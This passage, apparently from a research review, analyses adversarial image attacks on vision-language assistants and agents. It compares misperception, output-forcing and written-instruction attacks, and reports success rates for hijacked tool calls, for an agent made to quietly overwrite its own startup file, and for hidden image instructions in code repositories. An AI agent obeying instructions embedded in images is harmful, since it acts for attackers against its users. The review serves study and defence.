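The 66.7% is the share of descriptions that another model judged to be similar, and no agent took any action in that test. The attacks therefore can't be ranked by comparing this figure with the 0%, or with the 91.9% of clicks that the shopping attack achieved on models its makers could inspect. The threshold is also fairly loose, since two descriptions need only share a main subject to pass. An attacker who needs the model to see one particular person or product has a harder task.

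Wu and colleagues found that altered pictures changed a model's description more often than they changed an agent's actions. GPT-4V's description of the altered picture matched the attacker's in 58% of cases. The agent that wrote its own captions did what the attacker wanted in 43% of tasks, and the agent that saw only the screenshot did so in 21%. In a separate simulation that varied the picture's size and the text around it, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was large and no nearby text revealed its real content, and 13% of the time when the picture was small and nearby text did. Jia and colleagues gave each model only the picture and one fixed question, which is close to the conditions that most favoured the attack in that simulation.

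Even a like-for-like rate can go out of date, because a provider can change a model's replies by updating the service. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), another transfer study on leading models, gives this warning and adds that its rates describe the models and settings it tested, not every unseen model.

### Why the goals differ

#### Shared features

The usual explanation for why misperception transfers between models is that their vision encoders learn similar things. Any encoder trained on a great many captioned pictures has to tell dogs from boats, so a change that makes a dog look like a boat to several public encoders will probably do the same to one the attacker has never seen. The transfer rates match what this explanation predicts, but they are only indirect evidence for it, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the commercial encoders.

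Different encoders often rely on different parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divided pictures into patches and compared the fifth of the patches that mattered most to one model with the fifth that mattered most to another. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches that either model picked, was between 0.10 and 0.16 for pairs of encoders. Random choices would give about 0.11, which was also the overlap between the open assistant LLaVA and two encoders. If encoders do share features, those features probably represent what the picture shows rather than where to look for it. The overlap was somewhat higher, up to 0.22, for patches that matched a written description of the picture, which supports that reading.

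#### Too many possible outputs

Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks meant to force an exact output fail to transfer because a language model has so many possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 categories has 1,000 possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of N pieces of text has N^L possible outputs of length L. With 100,000 pieces and a length of 20, that is 10^100. An image only has to push a classifier over a boundary to fool it, but to force a tool call it has to make the model produce one exact output, and small differences in how models split up words or format conversations can prevent that.

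This is their hypothesis, and they did not test it. It would explain why pictures aimed at a short label on a shopping page transferred better than pictures that forced whole programs. It can't explain the failures of 2024, because any harmful answer would have counted as a success there.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar guess about the input: there are so many possible pictures that the search may easily find one that works on one model and no other. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels can take roughly 10^2,000,000 different forms, while the text attacks that do transfer between language models choose among at most about 10^100. The jailbreak picture from 2026 gives this some support, since its makers restricted the form it could take and it transferred better. But they also changed the target and other parts of the method, so the restriction may not explain the improvement.

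#### Data and representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on a model's data, the input that all models receive in the same form, from attacks on its representation, the numbers that each model computes internally. They claim that attacks on data can transfer to other models, but that attacks on representations can do so only if the two models happen to arrange their numbers in a similar way.

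They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers, the representation, and w weights those numbers to give the output. Now take a second model whose representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and whose weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotation cancels out, so the two models give the same output for every input, and any change to x does the same harm to both.

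If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the representation, the first model's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). When Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first model is as likely to push the second model's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The average size of the effect on the second model is only about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or 1.2% for a representation of H = 4,096 numbers.

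Gupta and colleagues argue that in an assistant, text is the data and a picture is more like a change to the representation. The picture reaches the language model through a connecting part, often called the projector, which translates the encoder's numbers into the kind the language model uses for words. Each developer trains its projector separately.

They tested several pieces of the argument:

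- With ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, changes to the pixels carried over from one to another, while changes to the internal layers mostly did not.
- With language models, they inserted computed numbers where the representations of words would normally go. These attacks failed between independently built models but worked between 13 versions of a single Llama model with different extra training.
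- With vision-language models, jailbreaks written as text and made with two models worked on some of 14 others up to 100% of the time, and on some not at all.
- When they skipped the projector and computed the attack directly on the numbers it hands to the language model, the attack transferred.

No one could post that last attack as a file, but it is the best evidence of why transfer fails, and it suggests that the projector is the obstacle. The 2024 experiments also suggest this, because changing how the projector was trained stopped transfer completely, even between models that were otherwise nearly identical.

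The account has gaps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by much more than a rotation. Their experiments also left out models that process pictures and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models of that type too, so a separate projector can't be the whole explanation. One of the two similarity measures also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently built language models, even though attacks between such models mostly failed, so a developer couldn't use that measure alone to judge whether a model was at risk.

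The misperception results appear to conflict with the idea that pictures behave like attacks on representations, because then the altered pictures of Jia and colleagues shouldn't have transferred either. The most likely explanation is that a misperception attack targets the vision encoder, which takes pixels as its data. Once the encoder represents a boat, any projector will pass on a boat, because its developer trained it to do that with ordinary photographs. A forced command needs a pattern with no ordinary meaning to pass through a projector that the attacker has never seen. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments. None of these studies tested it directly by making both kinds of picture with the same stand-in models and trying them on the same targets.

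If the account is right, output-forcing images may eventually work on closed models. Some researchers argue that models represent the world more similarly as they grow, and Gupta and colleagues point out that attacks on representations could then begin to transfer. There is no sign of this yet in the 0% results on the commercial models of 2026.

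## What harm follows if the assistant only misreads the picture?

Attacks that make a commercial assistant misread a picture succeed far more often than attacks that dictate its output, but the attacker gains only an honest answer based on the misreading.

Zhang and colleagues argue that misreading the picture is harmful enough by itself. People now ask assistants to check news photographs, compare products and give advice, and assume the assistant sees what they see. The researchers call the attack "AI authority laundering", because a false claim gains credibility when a trusted assistant makes it.

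The attack depends on users' trust in the assistant. They have no reason to believe one known for making things up, so a more honest and careful model is more useful to the attacker. Refusal training doesn't help, because a model that mistakes a dangerous medicine for a vitamin supplement has no reason to refuse.

The researchers count an attack as successful only if the reply serves the attacker and the person reading the exchange finds nothing odd about it. They measured the first condition on widely used models but did not test the second on people.

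### Events and faces

The researchers took photographs of eight well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They altered each one by at most 8/255 so that a vision encoder would match it with the words "fake news". Each of six models then judged every picture five times. For seven of the eight pictures, every model called the event fake at least once.

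In a second test, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine in turn, giving 90 pairings. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people in pictures.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
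| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | left out | left out |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | left out | left out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The results for events are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the unaltered photographs, though leading models would presumably call nearly all of them genuine. A bigger problem is that the files really had been altered. In one example, ChatGPT replied that the moon landing picture appeared altered or synthetic, which was true of the file but not of the event. In another experiment, models given an original and its altered version could identify the altered one by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore come from models detecting the alteration. Altering the same photographs by the same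 amount toward a neutral target would have helped to settle this. Whatever the cause, a user who asked whether the moon landing happened would get the same wrong answer.

With faces, hiding an identity was much easier than choosing a new one. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the person the attacker chose in only 22% to 54%. An attacker who wants to frame a particular person needs the model to name that person. With the limit on pixel changes halved to 4/255, the rate of naming the chosen person fell almost to zero, and making a model take a man for a woman worked only 23% of the time.

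The researchers also altered a screenshot of a news report about a drug arrest, and Grok wrongly named Elon Musk as the person in it. GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to answer, which suggests that refusal training is somewhat more useful than the general argument implies. A rule against naming anyone in a picture is triggered by the question, so it can work even when the model misreads the picture. But the two models applied the rule unevenly. Given an altered screenshot of a report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both named Musk in every attempt, although the article gave Ahn's name.

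Looking the picture up online may not correct the mistake. When researchers gave Google's reverse image search an altered photograph of Donald Trump, it returned results about Elon Musk.

### Medicines, mushrooms and watches

In the most worrying example, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. ChatGPT said it was generally safe to take during pregnancy. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, also each called it safe in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning.

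This was one picture, and the researchers had to raise the perturbation limit to 32/255, which let each colour value change by up to an eighth of the full range. The example question also asked for "the bottom line" without explanations, which removed the part of the answer most likely to reveal the mistake.

Two food examples involved Grok alone. One picture showed a death cap, the mushroom behind most fatal mushroom poisonings, altered to pass for an edible oyster mushroom. Grok confirmed another user's recommendation to eat it. The other showed a pufferfish altered to pass for a rockfish, and Grok supplied a recipe. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for either, so the examples show that such replies are possible but not how common they would be.

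In the product tests, every model recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch until the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to look like a Rolex to the models. Every model then recommended the $50 watch. In the opposite test, the researchers made an Apple Watch look like a toy made of candy by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, and most models switched to a cheaper Samsung watch.

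They also gave ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results with one product's picture replaced by an altered image of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than the others. A shopper who looked at the listing would see candy, so this trick works best on someone who lets the agent choose. The pictures that steered purchases by open agents served a similar purpose, but their makers tested them on thousands of tasks rather than one screenshot.

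The researchers also got banned pictures past content filters by causing the pictures to be misread, which is more a problem for the platforms than for the person asking a question.

### What no picture can do

To find the limits of the attack, Zhang and colleagues imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker with complete control over what the model sees. The oracle chooses the picture that people see, the target that the model sees instead and, in some settings, the question. The model then answers truthfully about the target. If even the oracle can't make the model state a certain falsehood, no real attack of this kind can.

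A model that only misreads the picture still answers honestly about what it thinks it sees. The attacker can get a false statement out of it only if there is some picture for which that statement would be the model's honest answer. If a user asks "who died today?", a model that can search the news has no honest reason to say "Elon Musk", whatever picture it sees. In the researchers' example, Grok rejected the story because it found nothing to corroborate it.

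An attacker who controls the question as well as the picture can use a misreading to start a false rumour. The researchers took a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, made Grok see a photograph of Musk instead, and asked, "who is it?" Grok named Musk, which was correct for the photograph it saw. Although Grok never said that Musk had died, anyone who read its answer under the headline would conclude that he had.

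On X, attackers can choose the question themselves by asking Grok under their own post, where other people can read the reply. But when a posted file reaches many people's assistants, those people ask their own questions, so a single misreading has to produce harmful answers to most of them. Mistaking one medicine for another does this, since nearly any question about the box gets an answer about the wrong drug, while a rumour about today's news mostly does not. The main risk from a file left online is therefore that assistants will keep misidentifying what it shows.

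### How the attack gives itself away

Text in a picture makes the attack harder because current models read well. When the researchers altered only the photograph inside a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words, but failed again when they asked the model what the article said about the person. In that case, the model read the headline, found the full article online and gave the right name. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed the larger perturbation budget because the models could read the text on the boxes.

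Long answers can also expose the mistake. The researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, so that Grok would see Roaccutane. Grok warned that the drug could severely harm a baby, and its long explanation named Roaccutane. A user holding a box of Tylenol would have a good chance of noticing. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave only the false warning. Many people like short answers, so this protection is weakest for users in a hurry.

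Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attentive viewer may notice the changes even at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, especially in high-resolution pictures. They argue that an attack can be worthwhile even if it fools only some users, and that attackers could make the marks fainter by choosing better-matched pictures.

They also call their success rates "strict lower bounds", because a real attacker could try many versions in private and post the best one. That is a fair point about the model's replies, but it is weak evidence of harm, because more wrong replies do not mean that more people believe them.

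### Slanting the answer

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can alter a picture so that a model still describes it correctly but with a slant the attacker chose. Asked about a chart of a falling share price, LLaVA normally said that the fall could hurt investors' confidence. Given an altered version of the chart, it called the fall an opportunity to buy. Another altered picture made it describe armed men as a liberation army, and a third made it call them terrorists.

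A perturbation that slants the assistant's reply is closer to output-forcing than to misperception, because it shapes the reply, though it doesn't fix the exact words. The slanted answer may be harder to catch than a wrong one because it fits the picture. Another model judged about 96% of the replies relevant to both the picture and the question.

The researchers used 15 pictures, 100 questions about each and three open models, with white-box access to all three. They allowed changes of up to 32/255. The table shows how often replies had the intended quality, first with the original picture and then with the altered one.

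| Attacker's goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Promotion of an investment | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Attacker's web link | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

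The attacks achieved most of their goals less than half the time, and the attempt to make InstructBLIP more negative had the opposite effect. Some of the successes would have looked strange to a user. In one example, LLaVA said an apple was red to represent the blood of Americans who had died for freedom.

The researchers then tried pictures made with one version of MiniGPT-4 on other models. The pictures usually moved the tone of the open models' replies in the intended direction. GPT-4o was the only commercial model in the test. Pictures meant to increase its positive replies reduced them from 28% to 23%, and those meant to increase negative replies raised them only from 5% to 6%. Pictures meant to make replies neutral raised the neutral share from 67% to 83%, but a neutral tone is of little use to a propagandist. The researchers had also picked the best of ten versions of each picture.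 They call the transfer results "robust", which is reasonable for the older open models but not for commercial assistants.

### Are people misled?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether users would find the slanted replies plausible or persuasive. Neither study asked users what they believed after seeing its pictures and replies, so evidence of how people respond has to come from assistants' ordinary mistakes.

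These mistakes are common. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content circulating online, and more than one gave misinformation even though no one had attacked them. An attacker could choose the mistake and the picture that triggers it.

Some wrong answers about pictures have spread widely. In August 2025, when users asked Grok about a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza, it wrongly identified the picture as one taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) reported that many people shared the answer and that the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron was accused of disinformation for posting the photograph. Grok made a similar mistake about pictures that a US senator had posted, and according to the German broadcaster DW, users then flooded the post with its answer. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based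 on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced false claims on social media to these replies.

These are the best real examples of the harm that Zhang and colleagues predict, since a genuine photograph lost credibility because an assistant misread it. But some people who repeated Grok's answer may not have been misled by it. The European Broadcasting Union's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a campaign by pro-Israel accounts to cast doubt on some of the photographs, and people who already wanted to dismiss them may have found Grok's answer convenient.

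Experiments can help show whether people believe AI fact-checks or use them only for convenience. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) ran one with 1,592 people in the United States for *@Grok Is This True?*. Fact-checks by AI models changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response also depended on their political party.

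Wrong verdicts matter more here. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an experiment in which people believed true political headlines less after an AI model had wrongly labelled them false. This supports the claim that a mistaken assistant can mislead people, but the participants were judging headlines, whereas people with a picture can check the assistant's answer against it.

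Most wrong answers also reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first months as a public assistant on X. Half of its replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply got no likes or reposts. The Gaza cases were exceptions, and they involved pictures people were already arguing about heatedly.

Requests to check pictures may also be a small part of what people ask. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a tenth of the January and February 2026 requests to Grok that contained phrases such as "is this true". Only about 5% of those with a recovered answer were about whether an image or video was authentic. That still suggests roughly 15,000 such requests in two months, and the true number is probably higher because they didn't search for "is this real", a natural way to ask about a photograph.

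Wack and Warren also point out a gap in how X corrects mistakes. Its Community Notes system, in which users add context to posts, can display a note that calls a post misleading but not one that confirms it is accurate. If Grok wrongly called a genuine photograph fake, no note could appear under the photograph to confirm it was real.

People sometimes reject what an assistant tells them. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of a White House dinner as authentic, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that users mocked the chatbot. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same photograph. Asking a second assistant is less reliable when the picture is adversarial, because one file can fool several models, as the Roaccutane picture did.

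The harm depends largely on whether the user could spot the error by looking at the picture. Most people can tell candy from a watch, but someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible usually can't judge the answer. Questions like that have the greatest potential for harm, but the evidence on them consists of a few striking replies. An unsupervised shopping agent is different, because a wrong purchase costs the user money even if nobody reads or believes the agent's reasoning.

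## Do instructions written in a picture work better than invisible changes?

Written instructions work better than invisible changes for getting a commercial assistant to carry out an attacker's command. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one line of readable text produced a harmful tool call in 47% to 85% of tasks, depending on the model, while computed perturbations almost never did. But a person can usually read the line too, and most models obeyed such text less often when researchers made it harder to see.

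Written instructions are the main alternative to computed perturbations because the attacker needs neither the target model's weights nor a stand-in model. The open assistants that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested in 2023 ignored plain text in pictures. But assistants now routinely read receipts, forms and screenshots for their users, so developers can't prevent these attacks by making assistants worse at reading.

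However, a model can read an instruction in a picture without obeying it. A model asked to find the date on a scanned letter may treat every word in the letter as content, including words addressed to the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may also get less training in following instructions from pictures than from typed text. When they wrote a plain description of the attacker's goal into each document, a method from the earlier benchmark VPI-Bench, the three commercial models made the harmful tool call in 0%, 9% and 18% of tasks.

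### What better wording achieved

Repeat-After-Me, the team's own attack, rewords the instruction. This alone raised the average success rate on tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7% across six models. An AI model then rewrote the instruction repeatedly, using up to 1,600 tries per task and judging each version by the target's reply. The user's question was unrelated to the attacker's goal, as in the tests of computed perturbations.

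| Model | Tool call, plain description | Tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Private detail, Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The tool calls included paying a bill, giving a guest access to a smart lock and deleting a code repository. The tools came from research benchmarks, so the calls had no real effects. But a call counted only if it was exactly right and in the format that agent software carries out. The figures therefore exclude badly formed commands, which caused many of the attacks in *AgentHijack* to fail.

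The model revealed private details at higher rates, but this matters less for a file posted online. The details appeared in the model's reply, which normally goes to the user, and the user probably knows them already. An attacker gains only where strangers can see the replies, as in a public chat channel.

The 47% for Claude and GPT-5.5 is the share of tasks for which the researchers found a working picture within 1,600 tries. The search stopped as soon as one reply succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure how likely the same picture is to work on the next user. Before any rewriting, the new wording succeeded in 4% of tasks on Claude and 6% on GPT-5.5, against 32% on Gemini. When a search on Claude succeeded, it typically took 17 rounds of 32 tries each. That effort may put some attackers off, but an attacker could do all of it in private before posting anything, so it doesn't protect users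 once the file is online.

#### Unknown questions and unknown models

Chen and colleagues ran separate tests of how well the attack works on questions and on models it wasn't made for. For new questions, they moved finished lines of text onto different documents with different questions and showed the results to the same model. The attack worked in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two thirds of the original rates.

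Text developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. The Gemini figure is somewhat uncertain, because the paper also describes it as 46% of the attacks that had worked on Claude, which would be about 22 tasks rather than 39. Even so, perturbations computed to force the same tool calls scored 0% on both models, so written instructions clearly transfer better than these perturbations.

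The team did not test both problems together, as a posted file would face them. If the two losses are independent, the attack would still work in roughly 13% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 26% on Gemini.

The set-up also helped the attacker in ways that a real website might not. The researchers put the picture in the user's own message, but an agent that finds a picture itself may receive it as the output of a tool. They did not test this, but they expect the attack to work less well that way, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than the user. The line of text also worked best along the top edge of the picture, and in other places the success rate fell to between 0% and 18% on Claude and GPT-5.5. An attacker would rarely get that position in a screenshot of a web page, because the top of a post is rarely at the top of the screen.

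### An agent in a public chat channel

In the live demonstration, a stranger's picture made OpenClaw overwrite its own notes, but this was a single run, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent's model. The success rates come from a simulation of the same kind of agent, with OpenClaw's built-in warnings against obeying outside material left in place. The attacker could send a message and a picture. In 100 variations of the task, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite a file it loads every time it starts, without posting anything in the channel that might alert people.

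| Model | Message alone | Message and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The rise from 0% to 90% suggests that a model can resist an instruction in text and still be open to one in a picture. The team didn't report a result for the picture by itself, and it designed the accompanying message to get past the warnings. That message is probably also why GPT-5.5 complied more often here than in the document test. An attacker in a chat channel can send the agent such a message directly, but a picture on a web page comes without one, so these rates apply more to agents in open chat channels than to agents that browse.

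### Can the text be too faint to notice?

Published results on near-invisible text seem to contradict each other. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined faint text with a computed perturbation and kept the total change within 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when the model's reply was similar enough to the attacker's sentence.

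| Model | Describing a photograph | Answering a question about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The method, CoTTA, succeeded at most 10% of the time when Chen and colleagues tried it on harmful goals in September. Even plainly written descriptions of the goal succeeded at most 18% of the time on the commercial models.

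Both sets of results can be right, because the tests had little in common. The sentences in the March study were short and harmless. One was a suggestion to search for a conference's website, and another was "none of the above", given as the answer to every question. A tool call has to be exact to work, but Ding and colleagues accepted any reply that another model scored above 0.3 out of 1 for similarity.

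That threshold matters a lot for the photographs. GPT-4o's replies had an average similarity of only 0.34, so the 74% that counted as successes must have averaged less than 0.46. A description that merely mentioned the hidden words could presumably have passed. The question test is stronger evidence because its average similarity was 0.82, the same as its success rate, which is possible only if the successful replies matched the attacker's sentence almost perfectly. But "none of the above" is also an ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question, so it was easier to get the model to give it.

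The pictures and models also differed. The covert method works at a fixed low resolution, which suits photographs better than pages of small print, and the later tests used newer models. Nobody has tried the method with both kinds of goal on the same set of models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Ding and colleagues present the attack as a way to make a model produce whatever the attacker wants. The September results are good evidence against that broad claim, but not against the narrower finding about short sentences.

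The covert attack also falls between the usual categories. Its perturbation makes a vision encoder respond to the photograph as it would to a picture of the attacker's words, much as a misperception attack makes a model mistake a dog for a boat. That may be why it transferred to commercial models when output-forcing attacks did not. The attack also includes faint text, which had little influence by itself unless someone asked the model whether the picture contained text. However, leaving it out lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 74% to 54%.

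#### Text blended into photographs

Attackers can also hide text without computing a perturbation, by choosing letter colours close to the background. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. Bright purple text succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. The most successful blended version reached 64%, and the most thoroughly blended one never exceeded 10%.

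The 64% figure is generous because the researchers sent each picture without a user request, so there was no other instruction to follow, and because the goal was a meaningless string of letters. They call the text nearly invisible but report no test of whether people notice it.

Chen and colleagues measured the same trade-off with a user's question present, and the results varied widely by model. When they reduced the contrast until the line nearly matched the page, success on tool calls fell from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With very small letters, success was 7% on Claude, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. An attacker therefore can't rely on faint or tiny text to work on every model, but at least one leading model of early 2026 followed instructions that a person could easily miss.

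### Picture files in software projects

In July 2026, two demonstrations used written instructions to attack coding assistants, which read a software project's files and write or review its code. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, called its attack Ghostcommit. The attacker puts instructions in an image file and mentions the image in AGENTS.md, a text file that coding agents read for guidance. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the agent then follows the instructions during a later task. The attack relies on the habits of human reviewers, who may check new code line by line but skip an attached picture. "Nobody looks at images," the researchers wrote in their disclosure, quoted in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

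The other demonstration, InkJect, came from DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products. The attacker puts a picture in a public code repository. According to the news site IT-Online, when a user asks a model to build a feature based on that repository, the model fetches the picture and reads near-invisible text in it, such as white letters on a white background. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that the hidden instruction could make the model create an extra administrator account, giving the attacker a way in. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models.

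The claim about white text is hard to reconcile with the 0% that later Claude and GPT models scored on low-contrast text. The user's request may explain the difference. Someone who tells an assistant to build what a repository describes has more or less asked it to follow instructions it finds there, while someone who asks about a scanned letter has not. If so, these attacks may work unusually well in coding. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the problem, and a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would happen.

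In Ghostcommit, the attacker also has to get both files into the project, and ordinary text directs the agent to the picture. InkJect is closer to a file posted for anyone to find, because a public repository can have many users and the picture stays there until someone removes it.

Browsers that act for their users have a related weakness. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison describes a report by the security team at Brave, which also makes a browser. The team found the weakness in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers, and called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for all such products.

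### The three attacks compared

The percentages in this table measure different goals, so they indicate only roughly how the attacks compare.

| | Misperception | Output-forcing | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Public models that resemble the target | The target's weights, or close copies of the target | Often none; many queries for resistant models |
| Visibility to people | Slight noise | Slight noise | Usually readable; faint text works on some models |
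| Reach across models | Wide: 56% to 81% on five recent commercial models | Narrow: about 0% on commercial models | Moderate: 20% and 39% on two commercial models, using text made for a third |
| Precision of control | An honest answer about a different picture | An exact string, such as a command | An exact tool call in 47% to 85% of tasks on commercial models, after many tries |

Often nobody is watching an agent's screen, so it matters less that a person could read instructions written in a picture. For an attacker who wants an unattended agent to do something specific, a computed perturbation currently has an advantage over written instructions mainly when the agent runs on an open model that the attacker can identify.

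## Does the effect survive compression, resizing, screenshots and printing?

Images altered to make a model misperceive what they show mostly still work after compression. Those computed to force a particular output or make a model break its rules often fail after mild recompression or slight resizing, unless their makers planned for it. Readable words probably survive best, since people read them in compressed images and screenshots every day. Processing can also help an attacker, because some files become dangerous only when software converts them.

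### Between upload and model

Websites usually alter the pictures people upload. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, summarise what earlier researchers worked out about Facebook by comparing uploaded pictures with downloaded ones. Facebook shrinks pictures larger than 2048 pixels. It also applies filters to improve how pictures look and saves them as JPEG files, with a compression strength that varies by picture. Outsiders don't know exactly how the filters work or how Facebook sets the compression strength.

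A feed may then show a reduced copy, which the browser resizes to fit the page. An agent's screenshot normally copies the displayed pixels exactly, so most of the damage comes from the resizing before and after it. Aichberger and colleagues allowed for the resizing after the screenshot when they made their malicious image patches.

Shrinking a picture tends to remove fine patterns and leave broad ones. A simple way to halve its width and height, for example, is to replace each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. If an attacker has raised two of the four pixels by 8 and lowered the other two by 8, the changes cancel out, whereas raising all four by 8 raises the average by 8.

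JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each square as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to fine stripes and checks. To save space, it divides the amount of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the step for one pattern is 20:

- The original picture has 43 of the pattern. 43 / 20 = 2.15, which rounds to 2, so the compressed picture has 2 × 20 = 40.
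- A perturbation raises the 43 to 48. 48 / 20 = 2.4, which also rounds to 2, so the compressed picture again has 40 and the change has vanished.
- A slightly larger perturbation raises the 43 to 52. 52 / 20 = 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the compressed picture has 60. A change of 9 has become a change of 20.

JPEG rounding can erase an adversarial change or enlarge it. The rounding steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, and stronger compression makes every step larger. JPEG also usually stores colour in less detail than brightness, so changes to colour alone tend to be damaged more.

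### Simulated processing

Jia and colleagues processed their misperception pictures in several ways before giving them to six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports similar tests of jailbreak pictures on Qwen-VL, an open model. The table gives success rates after each kind of processing. JPEG quality runs from 1 to 100, and higher numbers mean less compression.

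| Processing | Misperception, six commercial models | Jailbreak, Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | – | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% | – |
| JPEG, quality 50 | – | 6% |
| Smoothing over 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% | 9% |
| Only 16 levels per colour | 77.8% | – |
| Shrinking to 90% | – | 10% |
| Cropping to 90% | – | 7% |
| Light random noise | – | 91% |

Weak compression ruined the jailbreak pictures, while stronger compression barely affected the misperception pictures. The jailbreak pictures survived light noise but not shrinking by a tenth. Shrinking and cropping move parts of a picture relative to the grid of squares that the model works on, while noise leaves them in place. The jailbreak pictures therefore seem to depend on exact positions as well as fine detail. The *AgentHijack* pictures fit this explanation, since they stopped working when they moved slightly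 on a web page.

Misperception pictures probably hold up better because their makers need them to work on models they can't inspect. Such pictures can't rely on the exact details of any one model, which also seems to help them survive compression. A comparison of attacks gives this some support. Jia and colleagues' attack, which transfers best between models, kept 71% of its original success after smoothing, while two older attacks that transfer less well kept 54% and 55%.

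The size of the changes also affects whether they survive. With 16 levels per colour, neighbouring levels are 17 apart, and the attacker could change a value by up to 16. A value that has moved by the full 16 rounds to a different level about 16 times in 17, so most of the largest changes survive.

The 85.5% figure is probably too high. The same attack on the same six models averaged 75.0% when the researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures, but they used only 100 pairs for the processing tests. They also chose some of the attack's settings using samples of 100. The drop after processing is more reliable than the starting figure because each comparison used the same number of pairs and the same models.

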